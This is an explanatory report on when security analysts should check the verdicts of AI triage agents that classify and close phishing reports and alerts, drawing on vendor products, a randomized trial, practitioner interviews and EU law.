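# When security analysts should review the verdicts of AI triage agents

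## How an AI triage agent handles a case, and what its errors cost

An AI triage agent investigates a security report or alert and classifies it as malicious or benign without step-by-step human input. These agents work inside a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Some agents also close the cases they classify as benign, so no analyst has to open them. People who run SOCs, study them or sell to them disagree about when an analyst should check the agent's classification, or verdict. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after each kind of verdict and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

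### What triage decides

Detection tools on laptops, servers, networks and cloud accounts raise an alert when activity matches a rule, and employees report emails that look suspicious. Triage is the first sorting of these alerts and reports, to decide which ones to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes the usual division of labor: Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for further threats.

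People who write detection rules would rather have them fire too often than miss an attack, so the queue is long and most alerts concern harmless activity, while the number of analysts stays fixed. Ndichu and colleagues attribute alert fatigue to this mismatch. By their definition, a site has alert fatigue when at least one of three quantities exceeds what it can tolerate: the share of alerts left undecided, the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. (The survey's evidence for the drop in accuracy comes from analysts' own impressions and practitioner reports, so its size is uncertain.) Overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert with one rule, or skim by severity and rely on the tool's score, and a capable attacker can go unnoticed in the alerts they skip.

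Reported emails follow the same pattern. In most organizations, more than 90 percent of them turn out to be harmless, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025) on Microsoft's product blog. The malicious ones have already slipped past the mail filters, so probably few of them are easy cases. Microsoft estimates that manual review takes up to 30 minutes per alert. At that pace, an analyst can handle 16 reports in an eight-hour shift, and 1,000 reports take 500 hours. Thirty minutes is an upper figure from a company that sells the alternative, and obvious spam surely takes far less, but even at five minutes each, 1,000 reports take more than 80 hours.

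### One reported email, from the report button to the closed case

Microsoft released its Phishing Triage Agent as a public preview in August 2025. It has since renamed the agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts. Microsoft (2026) presented the wider version at that year's RSA Conference, a security industry event. The agent's handling of reported email is its most mature function and the easiest to follow.

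Suppose an employee receives an email offering a shared document, finds it odd and reports it in Outlook. The report creates an alert in Microsoft Defender, the company's security product, and the alert starts the agent. The agent assigns the alert to itself. It also tags the incident, which is Defender's case file for related alerts, so that analysts can filter the queue for cases the agent has handled.

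Next, the agent gathers evidence. It analyzes the email's text for suspicious patterns and examines screenshots of the message and the linked pages. It also "detonates" attachments and links, meaning it opens them in a safe environment and records what they do. It checks Microsoft's threat intelligence feeds and searches the organization's other security data for related activity. A large language model assesses what the sender wants the recipient to do. The whole process typically ends within 15 minutes of detection, according to cristinadagamah.

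The agent labels the alert True Positive or False Positive. These labels can mislead a newcomer, because "False Positive" means that the agent considers the email benign and the employee's suspicion unfounded. The agent also provides a plain-language explanation that cites the main evidence, and a diagram of the steps that led to the verdict.

After a malicious verdict, the incident stays open and in progress until an analyst investigates it. A separate Defender feature uses the agent's output to look for similar threats and propose remedies, which analysts review and approve. After a benign verdict, the agent resolves the alert. The explanation and log remain, and an analyst can still read the reasons and change the classification. However, the analyst has to go looking for the case, using its tag.

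The agent's dashboard would not distinguish wrongly closed cases from correctly closed ones either. It shows the number of incidents handled, the mean time to triage, and the split between true and false positives. If the agent wrongly closes a malicious email, the dashboard counts it as another false positive that was handled quickly.

Other companies build similar products. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) reports results that the security company Stellar Cyber published for its own agent. Over 124 days of customer trials, the agent closed 64 percent of 138,475 alerts as confident false positives, sent 15 percent to analysts as real threats, and routed the rest as informational. Stellar Cyber calls the study independent, though the data came from reports that its trial customers submitted. The agent disagreed with human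 analysts on 0.3 percent of alerts, or roughly 415, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many of those were attacks that the agent had closed.

In November 2026 Microsoft made a larger family of security agents generally available under the name Microsoft Perception. Microsoft (2026) says that the family's Triage Agent can triage about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent's verdicts are right. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) adds that security teams must approve high-impact actions in Perception's automated routines. This rule protects against unnecessary actions, such as cutting a healthy machine off from the network. It offers little protection when the agent misses an attack, because the agent then usually takes no action that would need approval.

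### The errors in 1,000 reports

The table gives an illustrative example in which an agent with 80 percent precision and 80 percent recall (both defined below the table) triages 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious. The percentages come from a trial of phishing triage, but the table does not describe the performance of Microsoft's agent or any other product.

| | Email is malicious | Email is benign | Total |
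|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdict: malicious | 94 | 24 (false alarms) | 118 |
| Agent's verdict: benign | 24 (missed threats) | 858 | 882 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

A missed threat, or false negative, is a malicious case that the agent marks as benign. A false alarm is a benign case that it marks as malicious. Statisticians call this a false positive, but that label means something else in Defender. The base rate is the share of incoming cases that are malicious, here 11.8 percent. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of malicious cases that the agent finds. Both are 94 out of 118 here, or about 80 percent.

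This agent's overall accuracy of 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that called every report benign would be right 88 percent of the time and miss every malicious one.

In the table, 97 percent of benign verdicts are right, against 80 percent of malicious ones, so an analyst who reopens cases closed as benign at random will read about 37 of them for each missed threat. But a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm takes an analyst's time to look at the email and dismiss it, at most 12 hours for all 24 at Microsoft's upper figure. After a missed threat, the attacker carries on. Copies of the email may sit in other inboxes, and an employee who learns that the report came back clean may click the link after all.

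At the same 30 minutes per case, reading all 882 benign verdicts takes 441 hours, or about 18 hours for each missed threat. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, those 18 hours cost about $1,100. Ndichu and colleagues quote IBM's 2024 estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach, so full review pays for itself if at least one in about 4,400 missed threats leads to a breach of average cost. This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that the SOC can buy more analyst hours. A team with a backlog would have to leave other investigations undone to free up the 441 hours.

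An agent's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of reports that are malicious. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports are malicious, and the agent in the table still finds 80 percent of malicious cases and wrongly flags 2.7 percent of benign ones, it finds 8 malicious cases and raises about 27 false alarms. Its precision falls from 80 percent to 23 percent. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with the formal version of this point, known as the base-rate fallacy. They also cite a measurement by Yang and colleagues in one large SOC, where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts contain 10 attacks. The agent would find 8 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms, and the 2 it missed would be among more than 97,000 benign verdicts.

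A review policy that works for reported emails may be impractical for raw alerts, where an analyst would have to reopen nearly 49,000 closed cases to find one error. Yang and colleagues measured a single organization, and other SOCs will have different rates, but the gap between 0.01 percent and roughly 10 percent is so wide that analysts should recalculate before applying results from one kind of queue to the other.

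### Three meanings of "calibration"

Arguments about review often turn on whether somebody has "calibrated" the agent, and the word covers three separate things.

Confidence calibration is the match between the probability an agent states and how often it is right. If an agent gives a hundred verdicts at 90 percent confidence, about ninety should be correct. Confidence calibration alone doesn't make an agent useful. An agent that gave every email in the table an 11.8 percent chance of being malicious would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help analysts sort them. Checking calibration also requires the agent to state a probability. Microsoft describes a two-way label with a written explanation, and the explanation can't replace a probability that somebody can compare with outcomes.

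Trust calibration is the match between how much analysts rely on the agent and how reliable it is. A team that accepts every malicious verdict from the agent in the table trusts those verdicts too much, since one in five is wrong. A team that redoes every investigation from scratch probably trusts the agent too little. How much analysts should rely on the same agent can differ between malicious and benign verdicts, and between emails and cloud alerts.

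Tuning means adapting the agent to one organization through instructions, context and feedback. For example, an administrator might tell it which domain the company's benefits provider sends email from. Microsoft's agent can store analysts' approved corrections and apply them to similar emails. Tuning can improve the verdicts but also disrupt the other two kinds of calibration, because it changes the agent's behavior. The agent's stated probabilities may then no longer match its results, and the analysts' sense of when to trust it may be out of date.

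### Before, afterwards, or a sample

"Human review" is an equally loose term. An analyst can review a verdict before it takes effect, and the alert then stays open until someone confirms that it is benign. This can stop an error before the case closes, but it keeps every such case in the queue that the agent was supposed to shorten.

With review afterwards, the agent closes the case at once and an analyst rereads it later. Any error stands until then and can cause harm in the meantime. Microsoft describes recent phishing activity that spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. Microsoft chose this example to sell fast automation, but if attacks like it are at all common, an analyst who reviews cases the day after they close will often be too late to prevent the damage.

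A SOC can also review only a sample of verdicts. If analysts draw 88 of the 882 benign verdicts at random, one in ten, they can expect to find two or three of the 24 missed threats, with roughly an 8 percent chance of finding none. Sampling is therefore poor protection, but it is much more useful for estimating how many threats the agent misses, particularly if the team repeats it every week. The dashboard doesn't show that figure. Microsoft's default combines two of these arrangements. Analysts approve the remedies for a malicious verdict before they take effect, but they see a benign verdict only afterwards, if at all.

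### Four views on when to review

Some people think an analyst should confirm every verdict, because the most harmful mistakes are among the cases the agent would otherwise close. Others support a resolve-benign protocol, in which analysts read only the malicious verdicts and the agent closes everything else, since closing those cases accounts for most of the hours saved. Others would decide case by case, based on how confident the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do. Still others would start with a trial in which analysts check the agent's verdicts, then let them check fewer as evidence of its reliability builds up.

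## The case for having an analyst confirm every verdict

People who want an analyst to confirm every verdict would let the agent gather evidence and propose a verdict, but would keep the case open until a person has decided it. Their argument should hold even for an accurate agent like the one in the table, which is correct on 97 percent of the emails it calls benign.

### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that nobody may ever reopen a case the agent wrongly closes. A false alarm reaches an analyst, who may notice the mistake. After a missed threat, a later alert may lead the SOC back to the email, but only if the attacker is careless enough to trigger one. Otherwise, the first sign may be the damage. Having an analyst confirm every verdict before the case is closed is the only way to ensure that a person sees every missed threat while there is still time to act.

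The agent also has less information about the organization than the people who work there. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, and one manager described a large language model (LLM) that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft if the system doesn't have the backup schedule. An analyst would have seen this false alarm under most review policies. The stronger reason to confirm every verdict is the opposite error, where a suspicious email looks routine to anyone unfamiliar with the company. An example might be an invoice from a regular supplier that the company dropped last year. Without that information, the agent has no reason to mark its verdict as uncertain, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to analysts wouldn't help.

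This premise will probably weaken with time. About half of the interviewees blamed poor context for the models' unreliable output, and some of them said SOCs fail to supply the right data. Tuning can supply some of the missing context, and Microsoft's agent already searches the organization's other security data. An analyst at an outside provider with dozens of customers may not know about the supplier either.

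The remaining premise is that someone has to answer for the decision. One chief information security officer asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when an LLM makes a mistake. The officer expected that customers whose files had been encrypted by ransomware would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology. If an analyst confirms each verdict, every closed case has a named person who saw the evidence. Opponents can reply that the manager who lets the agent close cases is also a named person and can answer for the policy as a whole. That seems right, but only if somebody measures how many threats the policy misses.

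The worry about closed cases applies only to benign verdicts. Advocates of confirming malicious verdicts too must rely on the arguments about local knowledge and accountability. The manager with the backups gave a reason of this kind, pointing out that a mistaken verdict disrupts the business if it leads the SOC to block a partner's domain or isolate a critical server.

### How Red Canary keeps the decision with a person

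Red Canary, a company that monitors customers' systems for attacks, requires an analyst to confirm every verdict in its phishing product. According to its guide for analysts, *Reviewing and Assessing Reported Phishes*, the agent labels each reported email "Phish" or "Not a Phish" and adds a summary and a list of suspicious features. The label is only a recommendation. Only a human analyst can set the final assessment, and the case is marked as awaiting assessment until one does, however clear the evidence looks.

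Under the guide, the analyst reads the agent's findings, checks them against the email's sender authentication results, domains, links and attachments, and then sets the assessment. The guide tells analysts to expect that the agent's label may contradict the official assessment. The product records who last took responsibility for the email and when, and logs every change to the assessment. Anyone who later asks why the case was closed can find both the analyst and the reasoning.

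A chain of smaller agents produces the label, according to Morton's *Train, triage, repeat* on Red Canary's blog. One agent turns the raw email into structured data and looks up the reputation of its domains. Another answers a set of true-or-false questions about the email, using ordinary code for some and a language model for others. A rules engine, which Red Canary can adjust for each customer, then classifies the emails that match a rule, and a final agent classifies the rest. The final agent's instructions include weights from a statistical model that Red Canary trained on emails its analysts had assessed.

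Morton says the whole system is 94 percent accurate, a company figure that he doesn't divide into missed threats and false alarms. At that rate, 60 verdicts in 1,000 reports would be wrong. If 118 of those reports were malicious, as in the table, the agent could be missing anywhere from none of them to about half. A customer who knew only the 94 percent figure would have good reason to want someone to check the benign verdicts.

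### What practitioners would hand over

Support for this arrangement is broad among the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed. They spoke to seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who test defenses by attacking them) and six managers or security chiefs, from 17 organizations. All had used LLMs. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and averaged 79 minutes. Participants listed possible uses of LLMs, ranked them by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. The interviewers then asked them to argue against that workflow and rate five risks.

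The participants were comfortable using LLMs to work with text. They valued summaries of threat reports, explanations of unfamiliar logs, training material for new staff and drafts of incident reports. One engineer's SOC was testing automated report writing at the time of the interview and later put it into production. But a majority would not give an LLM the core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. For triage, they thought an LLM could usefully compare a new alert with old ones and recommend an action, but most wanted the analyst to make the decision.

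Not everyone agreed. One analyst thought acting too late was riskier than acting on a wrong classification, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to alerts about one account logging in from two distant places. The security chiefs generally considered automation essential because of the number of alerts.

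In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance on the model as the highest risk, ahead of hallucination. They feared that an analyst would accept a wrong answer and let an attack through. They blamed several factors, including inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion and the model's ability to explain a wrong conclusion coherently. A few admitted that they don't always check the output themselves.

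These answers support having an analyst confirm every verdict, but they also give reasons to doubt it. Over-reliance, the risk practitioners fear most, is a failure of human review, so it could make their preferred safeguard useless. Participants thought inexperienced analysts were the most exposed to this risk, and inexperienced analysts usually work in first-line triage. A majority also thought LLMs should lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. If vendors built agents that way, benign verdicts would become more reliable, and analysts would have less reason to confirm every one.

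The study recorded opinions and did not test whether the models or the reviewers were right. The interviewers added over-reliance to the list of risks themselves, which may have made it more prominent, and volunteers for a study of LLMs may be unusually interested in them. Most participants were in Western Europe, and many based their judgments on general-purpose chatbots, which have much less information about an organization than an agent with access to its security data.

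### What 45 analysts asked a chatbot

Interviews show what people say they would delegate, while *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined what analysts actually asked a chatbot to do. It covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security monitoring company, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 percent concerned computer commands, typically asking what a command did. Another 22 percent asked for help with writing, and 11 percent concerned code. Only about 4 percent, or roughly 120 queries, asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

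Singh and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference among analysts for making the decision themselves. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency where much of the research took place, similarly said that analysts preferred evidence and context to a direct answer.

At least part of the 4 percent has a simpler explanation. This GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. It could explain a command but lacked the context of the case, so asking it for a verdict would have made little sense, even for an analyst who was happy to delegate. Its answers also often pointed out suspicious behavior and recommended next steps, so analysts could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

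The study measured how analysts used the chatbot. Singh and colleagues say that they had no data on triage speed, false positives, or the accuracy of the model's answers or the investigations, and that they cannot tell whether the chatbot led to better or faster decisions. Participation was voluntary, and one analyst sent about 600 of the queries. The results are decent evidence that analysts at one company used an early chatbot mainly as a reference tool, but they provide little evidence about whether analysts should confirm the verdicts of an agent that has read the whole case.

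### What EU law asks of human oversight

European law supports the accountability premise less than one might expect. The relevant rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text). It covers only high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking.

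Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to confirm every output. The exception is for certain biometric identification systems, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exemptions for areas such as border control. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. A provider can fulfill a duty to enable awareness of this bias with a warning and some training material, but a tired analyst may still approve verdicts without checking them.

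A triage agent would not normally be high-risk anyway. The closest category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, and *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which illustrates the Commission's draft guidelines, places a system that monitors an electricity grid's communications for intrusions and alerts security staff out of scope. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and the final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. An agent with a second purpose, such as rating employees' performance, would need a separate assessment.

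The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI systems built into products. So for now, and probably afterwards, a SOC that has analysts confirm every verdict does so by choice or because a customer demands it.

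### Whether confirmation saves any work, or checks anything

The main objection is that SOCs buy triage agents to shorten the queue, and an analyst who must confirm every verdict still has to work through the whole queue. Advocates reply that confirming a verdict is much faster than investigating a case from scratch, because the agent has already gathered the evidence and the analyst only has to judge it.

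The reply is plausible, but nobody seems to have published good timings. Neither Red Canary's guide nor Morton's post says how long an analyst needs per email. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the nearest evidence in its review of earlier work, an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that analysts wrote with an LLM could reduce their effort, but summaries that the LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. The experiment was about writing up incidents, so it doesn't show how fast analysts can confirm a verdict, but it suggests that an analyst who reads only the summary will sometimes lack the detail that would have changed the verdict.

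Suppose, for illustration, that confirming a prepared case takes five minutes. Analysts would then need about 83 hours for 1,000 reported emails, compared with 500 at Microsoft's upper figure. If they confirmed only the 118 malicious verdicts and let the agent close the rest, they would need about 10 hours. Confirming every verdict takes roughly 73 hours more and gives them a chance to catch 24 missed threats, at about three hours each. Given what a breach can cost, that is a good use of time for a SOC that has the hours available.

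Confirming every verdict on raw alerts would take far too much analyst time. At the attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, analysts who spent one minute on each of 100,000 alerts would work more than 200 eight-hour shifts to catch about two missed threats. Full confirmation is realistic for reported emails and other short queues with a fair share of real attacks. A SOC that wanted to confirm every verdict would first have to cut the number of alerts drastically.

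The other half of the objection is that confirmation may become a formality. The manager with the backups described how people could find that the LLM works, skip a review because skipping is easier, and keep skipping until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a person is looking. An analyst might stop looking carefully because someone who accepts every benign verdict in the table without reading will nearly always be right, and will rarely find out about the exceptions.

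The value of confirmation therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong verdicts under review that the analyst corrects. The three-hour figure assumes that the analyst catches every one. A hurried analyst who spends one minute on each benign verdict and catches a quarter of the errors would find six missed threats in about 15 hours. That is two and a half hours per threat, which looks better than three, but 18 malicious emails have still gone through, and each now has an analyst's name on it. The SOC can blame that analyst, but it is hard to call this accountability when the analyst had one minute per case and the agent's recommendation on the screen.

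To make the analyst form a judgment, Singh and colleagues suggest that review tools show evidence by default and leave out the label. Red Canary's guide recommends nearly the opposite, with the analyst seeing the agent's label before examining the email. This is probably faster, because the agent's findings show the analyst where to look. Hiding the label would still save time on gathering evidence, but less on judging it. If the point of confirmation is to have a second judgment, the analyst can't skip judging the evidence.

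## The case for reviewing only what the agent calls malicious

Under the resolve-benign protocol, analysts never see the cases the agent calls benign. In the illustrative batch of 1,000 reported emails, they would read 118 and leave 882 closed, including the 24 missed threats.

Microsoft ships its triage agent so that analysts review only the cases it calls malicious. This saves time, and Microsoft argues that the SOC gives up almost no protection in return. Analysts who see a benign verdict tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, so having them review those cases adds little.

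### A trial with 167 analysts

Microsoft's evidence comes from an experiment on its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups and had each analyst sort a queue of 25 emails into malicious and non-malicious. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its explanation, and the emails it called malicious came first. The 59 in the "Blind" group had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had arranged the queue.

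The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. Because Bono had no mistakes to show the analysts, he created some by reversing the verdict on ten malicious emails and five harmless ones and giving each a false explanation to match. For instance, he gave a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 the explanation that the agent had written for a harmless email from Microsoft 365.

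Each queue contained one invented missed threat and one invented false alarm. The agent's verdicts on the other 23 emails, four malicious and 19 harmless, were correct. Its precision and recall were therefore both 80 percent, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. He told the Aware group that about 80 percent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 percent of its benign verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues.

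For each email, all three groups could open a folder containing screenshots, the text, a list of links, images of the linked pages and sanitized attachments. Analysts earned four points for a correct answer on a malicious email and one for a correct answer on a harmless one. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed and paid them according to the result. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70 and the third $55. Everyone else who made a good-faith effort received $35, and those who didn't received $15.

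These rules rewarded copying the agent. An analyst in the Aware group who accepted all 25 verdicts unread would have scored 35 of the 40 available points. The group's average, calculated from its published results, was about 33, and copying would also have been much faster. The good-faith requirement presumably discouraged this, but analysts may have sometimes deferred to the agent because the pay made it sensible. Analysts in a busy SOC have similar reasons to hurry.

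### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. For this headline figure, he assumes that 11.8 percent of emails are malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes. In his pessimistic scenario, where 20 percent of emails are malicious and the agent has 80 percent precision and recall, the factor is 3.1.

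The Aware group reviewed its whole queue, so Bono applied the resolve-benign protocol afterwards, on paper. He counted the analysts' work on the emails that the agent had called malicious and left out the rest. He then compared two rates:

- Control group: share of emails that are malicious × share of those that analysts identify ÷ average time per email
- Protocol: agent's precision × share of its correct malicious verdicts that analysts confirm ÷ average time per flagged email

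Neither rate includes the agent's recall. An agent that found only half of the malicious emails would have the same factor of 6.5, as long as analysts handled the flagged emails equally well. The factor reflects how efficiently analysts use their time on the emails they open, but it doesn't account for threats that the agent closes.

Most of the gain comes from opening fewer emails. When 11.8 percent of emails are malicious, an analyst who reviews the whole queue opens eight or nine for each malicious one, while an analyst following the protocol with a perfect agent opens only one. At equal pace and accuracy, this difference would produce a gain of a factor of 8.5. The Aware group spent about 50 percent longer on each malicious email than the control group, which reduces that factor.

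Bono used the Blind group to divide up the gain, attributing 83 percent to the agent's ordering of the queue and 17 percent to its verdicts and explanations. Across the four scenarios, the share for ordering ranges from 78 to 87 percent. "Ordering" is an imprecise name for this share, because putting malicious emails first saves time only if the analyst stops after the flagged ones.

The Aware group reviewed the whole queue in only 11 percent less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.471). This is discouraging for anyone who wants an analyst to confirm every verdict and expects that to be quick. But the control group also had its evidence laid out in folders, so the trial couldn't measure the time an agent saves by collecting that evidence.

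Pinkston (2025) announced the agent's general availability in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* and reported the result as "6.5X more malicious alerts," omitting "per analyst minute." The control group identified 79 percent of its malicious emails, so no one could have found 6.5 times as many in the same queue.

### Whether the protocol misses more threats

Microsoft also advertises a 77 percent improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The score rose from 0.53 in the control group to 0.93 under the protocol, again with an agent that makes no mistakes. Analysts under the protocol can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, so with a perfect agent their precision is always perfect. With the 80 percent agent, the F1 score was 0.77, an improvement of 48 percent.

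That is still a large improvement, and it comes from higher precision. More than half of the emails the control group called malicious were harmless, so an agent that keeps such emails away from analysts prevents many false alarms.

Recall matters more for a protocol that closes cases unseen, but it was lower with the 80 percent agent, at 0.70 compared with 0.79 in the control group. The agent flags 80 percent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 percent of those, which leaves 70 percent. Bono adjusts for experience because the least experienced analysts had higher recall and the Aware group had fewer of them. After the adjustment, the protocol's recall is 4 points lower than the control group's, with a p-value of 0.497.

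Bono's trial was too small to settle whether the productivity gains reduce protection, though he concludes that they don't. It found no significant difference in recall, but that doesn't prove that recall is equal. One of his research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band around that of manual review, such as 3 percentage points either way, and his estimate lies outside that band. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from about 15 points worse to about 8 points better. For 118 malicious emails, that means anywhere from 18 more missed threats to nine fewer.

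The trial's rates also raise doubts about reviewing malicious verdicts. At those rates, analysts reviewing the illustrative batch would wrongly dismiss about 11 of the 94 real threats that the agent had found. They would also correct about 11 of its 24 false alarms, since the Aware group accepted 54 percent of the invented ones. By Bono's scoring, in which a malicious email counts four times as much as a harmless one, the SOC would do better to accept the malicious verdicts unread. The trial's participants were outsiders with no knowledge of the company, and a SOC's own analysts may do better. Even so, supporters of the protocol can't assume that human judgment is more useful on malicious verdicts than on benign ones.

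### What reviewers did with the agent's mistakes

Microsoft bases its argument mainly on how the analysts responded to the agent's invented errors. In the Aware group, 46 percent overlooked the missed threat, compared with 17 percent in the control group. For the false alarm, the rates were 54 percent and 48 percent, respectively.

Bono takes this to mean that analysts investigate malicious verdicts for themselves but tend to go along with benign ones, so showing them benign verdicts has little benefit. The difference for missed threats is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but each analyst saw only one error of each kind, so the percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 people in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. For false alarms, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the trial may have failed to detect considerable rubber-stamping of malicious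 verdicts in the Aware group.

The order of the queue may explain part of the result for missed threats. The control group could find the missed threat anywhere in the queue. The Aware group always reached it after the five emails the agent had flagged, somewhere among 19 harmless ones, when analysts may have been tired or no longer expecting threats. The Blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of seeing the verdicts, but Bono's breakdown by type of error compares only the Aware and control groups.

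The control group also raised more false alarms, calling 35 percent of the correctly closed harmless emails malicious, compared with 14 percent in the Aware group. People who are readier to call emails malicious will catch more threats. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell threats from harmless emails, which is usually measured by d′. On the emails that the agent called benign, d′ was about 1.2 for the Aware group and about 1.3 for the control group. So the agent's verdict seems to have made analysts more reluctant to call an email malicious, with little effect on how well they could tell the difference. This is a milder form of automation bias than ceasing to look at the evidence.

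### What it costs to catch a missed threat

Even with this reluctance, 54 percent of the Aware group caught the missed threat. Whether that is worth an analyst's time depends on how long the review takes. Bono's table lists the Aware group's processing times as 1.8 seconds per harmless email and 2.8 per malicious one, but the unit must be a mistake. At those rates, 20 harmless and five malicious emails add up to 50, close to his total of 50.5 for the whole queue. If the unit were seconds, an analyst would have opened and judged 25 folders of evidence in less than a minute. The figures make sense only as minutes, so the table below treats them that way and applies the trial's rates to the 882 benign verdicts in the illustrative batch.

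| Treatment of the 882 benign verdicts | Threats caught, of 24 | New false alarms | Analyst hours | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes them without review | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Analysts review them and see the verdicts (Aware group's rates) | 13 | 120 | 27 | 2.1 |
| Analysts review them without AI (control group's rates) | 20 | 300 | 35 | 1.8 |

Two hours of an analyst's time per catch costs little compared with a data breach. False alarms add to that time because someone has to take a second look at those emails. At Microsoft's upper figure of 30 minutes each, 120 false alarms take another 60 hours and raise the total to almost seven hours per catch. For reviewers who don't see the agent's verdicts, the total rises to about nine hours, so hiding the verdicts catches more threats but no longer takes less time per catch. At the assumed $60 an hour, seven hours cost about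 $400. Reviewing the benign verdicts would then pay for itself if at least one in about 12,000 of the threats it catches would otherwise have led to a breach of average cost.

Bono's claim that the benefit is small is therefore hard to accept for a SOC that has enough analyst hours, but much more convincing for one that doesn't. Suppose a team has ten hours for these 1,000 reports. If it read them in order of arrival at the control group's pace, it would get through about 256 and find roughly 24 threats. Under the protocol, it would read all 118 flagged emails in five or six hours and find about 83 threats. That is about four minutes per threat, whereas finding a threat among the benign verdicts takes two hours or more. Bono suggests that some organizations used to find so few threats for their effort that they hardly staffed this work, and those organizations would gain the most from the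 protocol.

The calculation also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were malicious, the agent would call about 965 reports benign, including about two of the malicious ones. Reviewers who saw the verdicts would spend about 29 hours to catch about one threat, and would raise about 135 false alarms. Most SOCs could use that time better.

Invented errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The missed threats in the trial were emails that the agent had correctly identified as malicious before Bono changed the label. Emails that deceive the agent are probably more convincing, so reviewers might catch fewer than 54 percent of them. But some real errors happen because the agent doesn't know the company, and an analyst who works there might spot those more easily than an outsider. Each analyst worked through only one queue, so the trial didn't test what reviewers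 do after months of benign verdicts that are nearly always right.

### Automatic closure in working SOCs

Sophos, which monitors its customers' systems for attacks, has published detailed results from a system that closes alerts automatically. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that the system processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61 percent of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36 percent.

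AACT is a statistical classifier that predicts whether Sophos's analysts would open an investigation into an alert. It doesn't investigate the alert itself. It relies mainly on how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. If the predicted probability is below a chosen threshold, the system closes the alert before it reaches the queue.

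To measure AACT's mistakes, Sophos has analysts triage a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample covers every category of alert and keeps the system from learning only from its own decisions. The low error rate therefore comes from a SOC that closes most benign alerts without review but still has analysts check some of them.

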